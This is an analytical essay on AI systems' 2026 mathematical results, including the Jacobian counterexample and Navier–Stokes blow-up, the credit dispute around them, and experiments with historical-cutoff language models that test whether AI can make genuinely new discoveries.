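OpenAI found the proof while testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a system around it to search through proof strategies. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians who examined the result, reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", after which people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. A single attempt can still involve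 a lot of search. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, read the model's reasoning trace and found that the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples, moved quickly through ideas from many areas, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

Nearly all the tools were already in the literature. Mathematicians had used the same towers of fields to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. In this problem about the plane, the new step was to keep the primes fixed and let the field grow. Sawin explains that people might have missed this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one field and take ever more points from it. That gives Erdős's bound again for any field, so there was no obvious reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields and thought of letting their size grow, but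 was put off because such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

The nine disagree about how much credit this deserves. Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's, although nobody had a reason to assemble them. Thomas Bloom says mathematicians can learn from the proof that number theory is more relevant to such problems than they suspected, but that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

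### A map that cannot be undone

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together go to different places. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that distant points must then go to different places too, and that a map of the same kind can reverse the original.

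On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who also worked on the elliptic-curve records, posted a counterexample that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. It turns (x, y, z) into

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), and
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand; for the second point, for example, the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Computer checks followed almost at once, including one in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

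Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, was unimpressed, saying in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that there are a lot of polynomials and machines can easily check them all. The mathematician Terence Tao gives a calculation that counts against this in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Three general polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients, but their Jacobian determinant can have terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to vanish (the post says 1,299). If each of the 360 coefficients could be any whole number from −10 to 10, there would be about 10^476 maps to try. Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the example.

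Something must therefore have guided Fable toward it, but the announcement did not explain what. Another mathematician, Bartosz Naskręcki, cautioned that the result had taken more than a one-line prompt. Aaron Lou, a researcher at OpenAI, reported that an internal Codex model had found essentially the same counterexample by itself. If so, more than one company's models could find the idea.

People soon worked out why the map behaves as it does. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. Multiplication therefore sends three pairs of factors to the same cubic. But as long as the linear factor's root differs from the other two, it can still be told apart from them after a slight change to the cubic, so nearby pairs have different products. Multiplication is thus a map that separates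 nearby points but not distant ones. The construction also needs a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that a suitable slice exists, but still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why it works.

*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) reports that Andy Jiang also used AI to find a geometric explanation within a day. Meanwhile, Alexis Gallagher used GPT-5.6 to construct an infinite family of counterexamples. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) then constructed counterexamples in every higher dimension, with Fable's help on the proofs. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote his post.

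Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained in Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) that AI gives the "how" without the "why". In this case, much of the explanation came within days. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Fable used the same geometry to find the map or reached it through algebra alone.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

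The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether fluid motion that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a case where it does not. A fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and it forms an inward-spiralling vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

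The force may make this sound easy, because one can choose almost any flow and calculate the force it would need:

force = acceleration + momentum carried by the flow + pressure gradient − friction.

But in a flow that blows up, these terms become enormous, and the force usually does too. The official problem requires a smooth force, so the terms have to cancel almost perfectly.

The general strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians working in Spain. They stack an infinite series of "layers", each a well-behaved flow, which together produce a blow-up. Martínez-Zoroa developed the technique in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. By 2023 the pair had used it on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with a rough force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI relied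 heavily on their work, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth.

OpenAI began on 1 September with groups of agents. The agents were copies of a model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove, and also set easier problems. About 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups. They also switched to a better version of the model partway through.

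The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This fits the programmer Simon Willison's estimate that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. At that rate, Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million.

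### Whether OpenAI's model learned from Buckmaster

OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. In August, using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, they had extended the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to prove blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

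Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes a public statement in which Buckmaster set out his suspicions. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem using a smooth force, and doubted that a model would choose that route within days from the problem statement alone. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions and says he got no answer. But he says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data, and that he is not accusing anyone.

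OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. It also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result involves no outside force. Live Science reports that OpenAI also denied that anything Buckmaster typed into Codex in the preceding two months could have influenced the model.

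If both of OpenAI's statements are accurate, only older data could have reached the model. Buckmaster and Alpöge made their main advance in mid-August, so the model could not have learned it from their sessions. At most, it could have learned from earlier sessions that two experts considered the route promising. The published record can also explain why OpenAI's agents took that route. The official problem lists the versions with a force, OpenAI assigned agents to each version, and the agents could look up earlier research. The remaining gap may also have been fairly small, since Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* reports Tao's view that the method behind the Euler result was, in principle, not far from one that would work for Navier–Stokes.

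This makes an independent discovery plausible, though outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's account of its data. Even if Buckmaster's suspicions were right, the central method would still have come from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the dispute would concern the last step. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since gone further with a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, which Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

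### Three numbers that sum to zero

The fourth result concerns how fast a computer can solve certain problems. One is 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 3 and 4 do. The obvious method takes each pair and looks for the number that would cancel it, which takes about n² steps for n numbers. Another is the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map. Standard methods take about n³ steps for n places.

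Computer scientists had found faster methods, but none that lowered either exponent. They hypothesized that neither could be lowered, and *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) lists these two hypotheses among the three main ones in their field. Researchers used the hypotheses as evidence that many other problems have no faster solution either.

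*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted both hypotheses in October 2026, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explains that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. Researchers already knew that a fast enough algorithm for finding a certain kind of triangle in a network would refute both hypotheses, as the problem page *Exact-Weight Triangle* explains.

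The new algorithm has no practical use. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1.6% smaller than n², and the list would need about 10^376 numbers before the number of steps halved, even ignoring the algorithm's overheads. The result matters because it shows that the exponents can be lowered at all. It also shows a limit of search systems such as AlphaEvolve, which score programs by running them, because no running-time test could have detected a saving this small. The model had to find an argument that the algorithm would be faster on lists far too long for any computer.

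### Known tools, cheap checking or new ideas

One explanation for these results is that models combine known tools on an enormous scale. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, suggests a way to make this precise. He measures a proof's difficulty roughly by the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, the hint might begin with three instructions:

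1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
3. Try number fields of increasing size, but keep the primes small.

Gowers's scheme measures the length of advice by how surprising it is. "Look for a counterexample" would normally count as about one bit, but as about 4.3 bits for an expert who gave the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false.

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible hints. A patient searcher could try all of the roughly one million 20-bit hints, but not all the 60-bit ones. If 10,000 agents only guessed independently, they could cover hints only about 13 bits longer than one agent could in the same time. OpenAI's agents did more than guess, since they built on the Euler result and on one another's findings. But they also had the layering method from the start, which would probably have taken a long hint to convey to someone who had never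 seen it. Known tools and scale therefore explain much of the Navier–Stokes result, but less of the unit distance proof, which came from a single run.

A second explanation is that models succeed where answers are easy to check. This fits the Jacobian counterexample best, because anyone can test a proposed map in moments. Yet Tao's count implies that easy checking would have been useless without good proposals. This explanation also tells us little about the other three searches. Lean checked the Navier–Stokes proof only after the agents had finished, people had to read the unit distance proof, and running a 3SUM algorithm can't establish its exponent. For most of the work, the models had to judge for themselves which arguments were promising. They may have learned to do so from verifiers during training, in which case checking mattered earlier.

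The remaining possibility is that the models invented new concepts. Early in 2026 people could still argue that models had produced no useful ones, and in March Steven Byrnes doubted that a closed group of language models could invent any. If "concept" means a new kind of mathematical object or a new way of organising a subject, the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results do not clearly refute this view. The first used existing number theory, and the second extended a method that people had invented. The Jacobian counterexample is closer to an exception, since it revealed an unexpected way for a map to separate nearby points but not distant ones. But people and other AI systems extracted that idea from the counterexample afterwards, and it rests on familiar facts about factoring polynomials.

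The broader claim that models had no useful new ideas is now false. Letting the fields grow while keeping the primes fixed was a new idea for the unit distance problem, and Sawin's explanation shows that it did not follow by routine steps. It counts as a new insight in the sense used here. In Boden's terms it is combinational, because it joined two existing areas of mathematics. Wood believes experts could have found it, but it still counts as a new insight, since the same is true of many human discoveries.

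Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample. He thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have required a major new idea, like the surprising ones Larry Guth and Nets Katz used on a related problem. But he predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that, even in hindsight, people would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

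Unlike many problems in science, all four had precise statements, supplied by people, and a definite standard for success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities in general to keep improving quickly.

Some of this gap appears within mathematics. Buckmaster called his and Alpöge's Euler paper "AI slop", although Lean had verified the result. A proof checker can confirm that every step follows, but not whether anyone will understand the argument or learn from it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that the questions machines ask are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false".

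But the gap isn't absolute. AI helped to find the Jacobian counterexample and also to explain it, and explanation is closer to open-ended work. Gowers expects models to become good at building theories, choosing definitions and asking interesting questions. The gap may also look larger than it is because success at open-ended work is harder to measure. People can see when a model has proved a conjecture, but they may need years to decide whether a new definition was useful.

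### What only the laboratories know

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the training methods behind these results, so outsiders can't tell what imitation, RL and search each contributed to an idea such as growing number fields. The model's reasoning trace doesn't settle this either. Gowers suggests that a good deal of thinking may take place behind each step the model writes down.

If nobody outside the company can search the training data, nobody can rule out that a forgotten paper or a user's draft contained the decisive idea. Wood points out that the unit distance proof did not cite closely related work. When a human author leaves out such references, other mathematicians assume that the author reached the ideas independently, but a model may have trained on all of that work.

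Most failures also go unreported. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, and about 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Without knowing how often such efforts fail, nobody can say how reliably they lead to discoveries. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned of almost this situation in a thread. *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* summarises his concern that a company might solve the problem with enormous computing power but keep the process private, and so add almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI did publish a general account of how its agents worked, as well as its proof, which others can study and extend.

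Publishing the prompts and traces would show more of the search, but not what the model had learned beforehand. A better test would be to train a model only on text from before Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation and see whether it ever proposes stacking the layers.

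## Testing for new insight with later knowledge withheld

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in early 2026, according to Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). The test would give an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and see whether it can produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

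An ordinary model can't take this test because its training data explains general relativity many times. If it derived the theory from the physics of 1911, nobody could tell whether it had reasoned its way there or remembered the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. A model trained only on text from before the theory can't remember it, so if it produces the theory, the ideas must have come from that text, from its own search or from hints in the question.

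The cutoff year determines which ideas a model would have to find for itself. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that in 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. It follows that gravity and acceleration must be indistinguishable over a small region. Einstein published this equivalence principle in the review, so text from before 1911 includes it. A model trained on that text would still have to find the mathematics of curved space, which Einstein took up in 1912, and then the right equations, which he reached in November 1915. To test whether a model could also find the equivalence principle, the text would have to stop in 1906.

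The wording of the question matters too. A prompt such as "Find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity" gives the model a problem that Einstein had to choose for himself. Researchers could also use Gowers's measure of difficulty, the shortest hint an expert would need, by measuring how much help a model required.

### GPT-1900

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters, which makes it tiny by current standards. Hla's documentation describes four stages of training:

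1. The model learned to predict 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.
2. It continued in the same way on physics texts.
3. It imitated about 32,000 conversation pairs, from which Hla had removed strong opinions and political positions so that the model would concentrate on science.
4. It trained by RL on experimental results that contradict nineteenth-century physics.

The results in the last stage included the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies, and radioactive decay. The model had to work out why the physics it knew failed to explain them. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that one version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation after 385 training steps. A later version, v11, did better.

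These scores are weak evidence of whether the model could have found quantum theory. Each question presents an observation that somebody chose because it turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick it out from many other puzzles. Explaining why an old theory fails is also much easier than proposing a new one.

Another weakness of the RL stage is that whoever designs the scoring in 2026 knows quantum theory. The scores favour some explanations over others, so over many attempts they can gradually pass some of that knowledge to the model, even if it never reads a modern sentence.

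Some later text also got into the training data directly. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes a version whose second stage used physics texts from up to 1905. This could matter a lot, because Max Planck proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts. Hla also made a companion model from text up to 1905, and *GPT-1905* notes that the model had learned about Planck's early work. If a model trained on such text said that energy comes in units, it might just be repeating Planck. Hla therefore made a stricter version with a new base model and a filtered set of physics texts, all from before 1900.

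### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford present in *Introducing talkie* (2026), is four times as large, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and the same amount of computation, on text from the web. Comparing the two lets researchers separate the effects of old text from those of a small model.

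The twin did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect much of the remaining gap comes from the scanning software that turned printed pages into text. In a separate experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents.

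To test how well Talkie could predict the future, the researchers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured its average prediction penalty. The penalty rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with 2,344 events on several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. These models also predicted events after their cutoffs less well, while Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed little change across the centuries. The rise therefore reflects the historical models' lack of later knowledge, not just a change in how people describe events. But the penalty is a poor measure of foresight, since a model that predicted a war could still be penalized for failing to predict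 the generals' names.

The programming test comes closer to testing for new ideas. Python dates from 1991, so no text from before 1931 contains a program written in it. Levine and colleagues gave their historical models a few example Python functions, asked for new ones, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though performance improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is a sensible inference about how to undo an operation, but it falls well short of learning to program.

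This is also a small version of Byrnes's thought experiment about a model that has never encountered linear algebra, and he would predict this result. But a model this weak might have done badly even if its design were well suited to learning from context. A fairer comparison would use a modern twin trained on text with all the code removed.

Information from after Talkie's cutoff also leaked into its training data. When asked about 1936, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed several of his laws. The full model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can come from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. A single modern preface to a physics book could ruin a test of discovery, even though a few facts about Roosevelt hardly affect a test of arithmetic.

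Training Talkie to hold a conversation introduced further modern influence, because Claude judged its answers during training. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the bulleted lists that modern chatbots often use. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by building every training response from a passage written before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of common function words. They still used modern models to write some of the questions and choose among the examples.

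### What small models can show

Luo and colleagues also tested several models on ARC, two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
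| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900's base model did no better than chance on the harder set. Some of the questions depend on later science or unfamiliar wording, so the scores understate what the historical models can do. Even so, nobody would expect a system at this level to reinvent physics, and its failure to do so is almost no evidence about what imitation could achieve with a stronger model.

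Talkie's pretraining took about 2×10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Anthropic gives a figure of under 10^26 for most of its 2026 models, so they may have used up to 5,000 times as much. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a historical model in the summer of 2026 at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter Talkie among the largest historical models.

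The supply of old text will also limit later models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less. The mix of text is also poorly suited to the purpose. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, and both TypewriterLM and Talkie were trained on English text, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on wrote in German.

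Yet Einstein needed far less text than any of these models. Someone who reads eight hours a day for twenty years gets through fewer than a billion words. The old libraries evidently contained enough text for a person to make the discovery, so the shortage has more to do with how much text current models need to learn.

### Facts that appear only once

Even if nobody can yet train a strong model on old text, theory may still help us understand what imitation can discover. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old idea in statistics. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 10 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 10%. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

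The same reasoning applies to facts in training data. Imagine that each document states one fact, and define

once-seen rate = number of facts that appear exactly once ÷ number of documents.

If the rate is 0.10, about 10% of the true statements in future documents will be new. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, should therefore give about 10% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. They assumed that all unseen statements look equally plausible and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Under those assumptions, nearly every new statement a calibrated model writes is false, so discovery is practically impossible.

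Uzunoglu and colleagues change the first assumption. In science, the known facts make some unseen statements more plausible than others. A chemist who knows thousands of compounds can name a few untested ones that probably exist and any number that almost certainly don't. The researchers call the plausible group the frontier. Given the training data, each statement on it has a chance of being true between a lower limit α and an upper limit β. They then prove, with high probability over the choice of training data, that

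expected share of output that is a discovery ≤ β × (once-seen rate + calibration error + sampling term).

The calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of documents grows. Suppose the once-seen rate is 0.10, the calibration error is 0.02 and β is 0.5. Leaving out the sampling term, the cap is

0.5 × (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.06,

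so at most 6% of what the model writes can be expected to be new and true. With 10,000 documents and 95% confidence, the sampling term adds about 0.035, which raises the cap to about 0.078.

There is also a minimum, which depends on how much of the model's new output consists of arbitrary statements beyond the frontier. If half of it does and α is 0.1, the minimum is about 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.004, again ignoring small terms. Calibration error lowers the minimum and raises the cap.

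Discoveries also come with falsehoods, at a rate that depends on how plausible the frontier is:

α ÷ (1 − α) ≤ discoveries ÷ falsehoods on the frontier ≤ β ÷ (1 − β).

With the same numbers, the model would produce between one and nine falsehoods for each discovery. If a model reached the 6% cap, at least 6% of what it wrote would also be plausible falsehoods, in addition to any arbitrary ones. In a more speculative field, where only one candidate in a thousand is true, each discovery would come with 999 falsehoods. These ratios quantify Sutton's complaint that a pure imitator can't tell its good new ideas from its bad ones.

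The cap limits the share of statements that are discoveries, not their total number. With a cap of 6%, 10,000 statements could include 600 discoveries, and a verifier could pick them out if the field had one. The cap also loosens as the calibration error grows. RL can move a model's probabilities away from those of its training text and toward whatever a verifier rewards, so the theory constrains a model that only imitates much more than one that searches. Nobody can yet calculate the cap for a real model, because α and β are hard to estimate, as Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge.

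### Predicting new materials and DNA changes

The researchers could test whether more once-seen facts lead to more discoveries. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal's structure that did not give its composition. It had to name the exact formula. Training examples came from a database as it stood in November 2024, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both models tested, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, had finished learning from general text before November 2024.

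The researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples in which the share of once-seen examples ranged from none to all. They counted an example as once-seen if no other example in the set used the same combination of elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide both combine hydrogen and oxygen, so neither would count if both were in the set. In a second stage, the models trained on 4,000 more examples with reasoning traces written by Claude Opus 5.

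In the genomics task, the model received a 200-letter stretch of DNA and a target level of activity in three kinds of human cell. It had to find the single change to the DNA that produces that activity. Here an example counted as once-seen if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other.

In both fields, the models found more of the right answers as the share of once-seen examples rose. This held for both models, after both stages of training, and with either 1 or 16 attempts per problem. More reasoning before each answer raised the success rate without changing the pattern. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the older database, its false answers increased along with its discoveries, as the theory predicts.

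A set with more once-seen examples is usually more varied, and variety alone might have increased discoveries. To check this, the researchers drew each set of 10,000 examples from exactly 5,000 combinations of elements. At one extreme, every combination appeared twice. At the other, 4,000 appeared once and 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still rose with the number of once-seen combinations.

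When gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage examples three or five times instead of once, its calibration got worse in the sets with many once-seen items, and those sets lost their advantage. Once-seen examples from genomics tended to help with materials, but only if the model had trained on materials too.

These results are good evidence that rare examples help a model make correct predictions about unseen cases. They are weaker evidence for the theory, which counts individual facts, because the experiments counted combinations of elements and overlapping stretches of DNA. Because Claude Opus 5 dates from July 2026, its training data could have included materials in the newer database, although the models showed the same pattern before they trained on its traces. The discoveries are modest, and exploratory in Boden's terms, since each answer fills a gap in a field whose rules people already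 understand. The researchers counted only exact matches with the recorded answer, so the models may have made valid suggestions that earned no credit.

### Zahavy's argument about axioms

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, argues that general relativity required something different in kind. He relies on the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three types of inference, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction is concluding that a handful must be white because all the beans in the bag are white. Induction is concluding that the whole bag is probably white because handful after handful has been white. Abduction is finding white beans on a table near a bag of white beans and explaining them by supposing, perhaps wrongly, that they came from the bag.

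According to Zahavy, Einstein couldn't have reached his starting assumptions by induction, because the data gave him almost no reason to change anything. Experiments had shown that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein couldn't have deduced the assumptions either, because deduction has to start from assumptions.

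Zahavy concludes that Einstein reached his insight by abduction, by imagining what a falling person would feel. He calls language models "structurally incapable" of this step because they have no experience of the physical world. He proposes connecting them to simulated worlds in which they can act, so that a model could cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid an error that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein's collaborator Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them, because he wrongly concluded that they didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. If Zahavy is right, a model could pass Hassabis's test without making the jump, because the equivalence principle was already in print by 1911.

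Several replies dispute the need for a body, and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two of them. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by mostly deductive steps, starting instead from quantum theory and a particle that carries gravity. Michael Farmer argues that some abductions consist of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a diagram can reveal without any physical sensation. Einstein's identification of gravity with acceleration may be an example.

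Balani and Panda add the case of Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this by assuming that energy is exchanged in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant, and he didn't need to imagine any bodily experience to do it. This is a good counterexample to Zahavy's explanation, although data played a larger part than Balani and Panda allow, and the infinity a smaller one. Planck had first fitted a formula to new measurements and then introduced the units to derive it.

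Balani and Panda's explanation is that a system will give up a rule only if being wrong carries a physical penalty. A language model with fixed weights uses the same energy for a true answer as for a false one. They cite tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered every question correctly when it had to recall known results but only 17% when it had to go beyond familiar cases. The spread of its next-token probabilities hardly changed, so its confidence was about the same when it was wrong. These results show a weakness, but they don't show that the penalty has to be physical. RL already penalizes errors during training, and an agent can discard a rule after a failed check however much energy it uses. Balani and Panda have not tested their proposal.

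Zahavy's argument about induction also applies only to systems that learn solely from errors in predicting observations. But he says that Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which works through fields, and that an AI searching the literature could notice this conflict. A system can then score candidate theories by their consistency, as in mathematics. A candidate would have to agree with special relativity, match Newton's law where gravity is weak and, ideally, explain Mercury's orbit. Those conditions can guide a search even without new measurements. The experience of falling doesn't explain much of Einstein's insight either, because people had been falling for thousands of years before him.

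No one has shown that a model can propose the assumptions itself. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list examples by AI systems for the first two, but only a question mark for the third, where they put general relativity. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't fill that gap, because they all answered questions that people had already stated within existing mathematics.

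### Physics with different laws

Another way to withhold the answer is to ask about imaginary worlds. Zhang described such worlds to strong modern models, giving each model 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, and asked them to work out the laws. Each model had to propose rules, restate them precisely enough for others to use, predict what would happen in new situations, and look for errors in its own work. It started each of these four stages afresh, with only its earlier answers. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "inertia" so that the models couldn't rely on textbook phrases.

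In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity, whereas in ours it equals mass times acceleration. A block reaches full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier objects fall faster. In the third, called Decay World, every directly measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at each world. An attempt passed only if the model succeeded at the first three stages and, in the first two worlds, organised its rules well. Six of the 15 attempts passed in the first world, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

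The models did better in the first world than the totals show. Claude and GPT found suitable rules in all ten of their attempts, but Claude still failed twice because it distorted a rule when restating it, and GPT failed three times only because its list of rules was repetitive or poorly organised. Gemini found suitable rules once. In its other four attempts, it reintroduced the real law of motion, although the observations contradicted it.

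The mistakes in Decay World were more revealing. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size with the laws of real physics. For example, if a planet's distance from its star and the length of its year both shrink by 1% a second, each is at 90.4% of its starting value after ten seconds. A model that calculated the year from the distance with Kepler's law would get 86.0% for the year.

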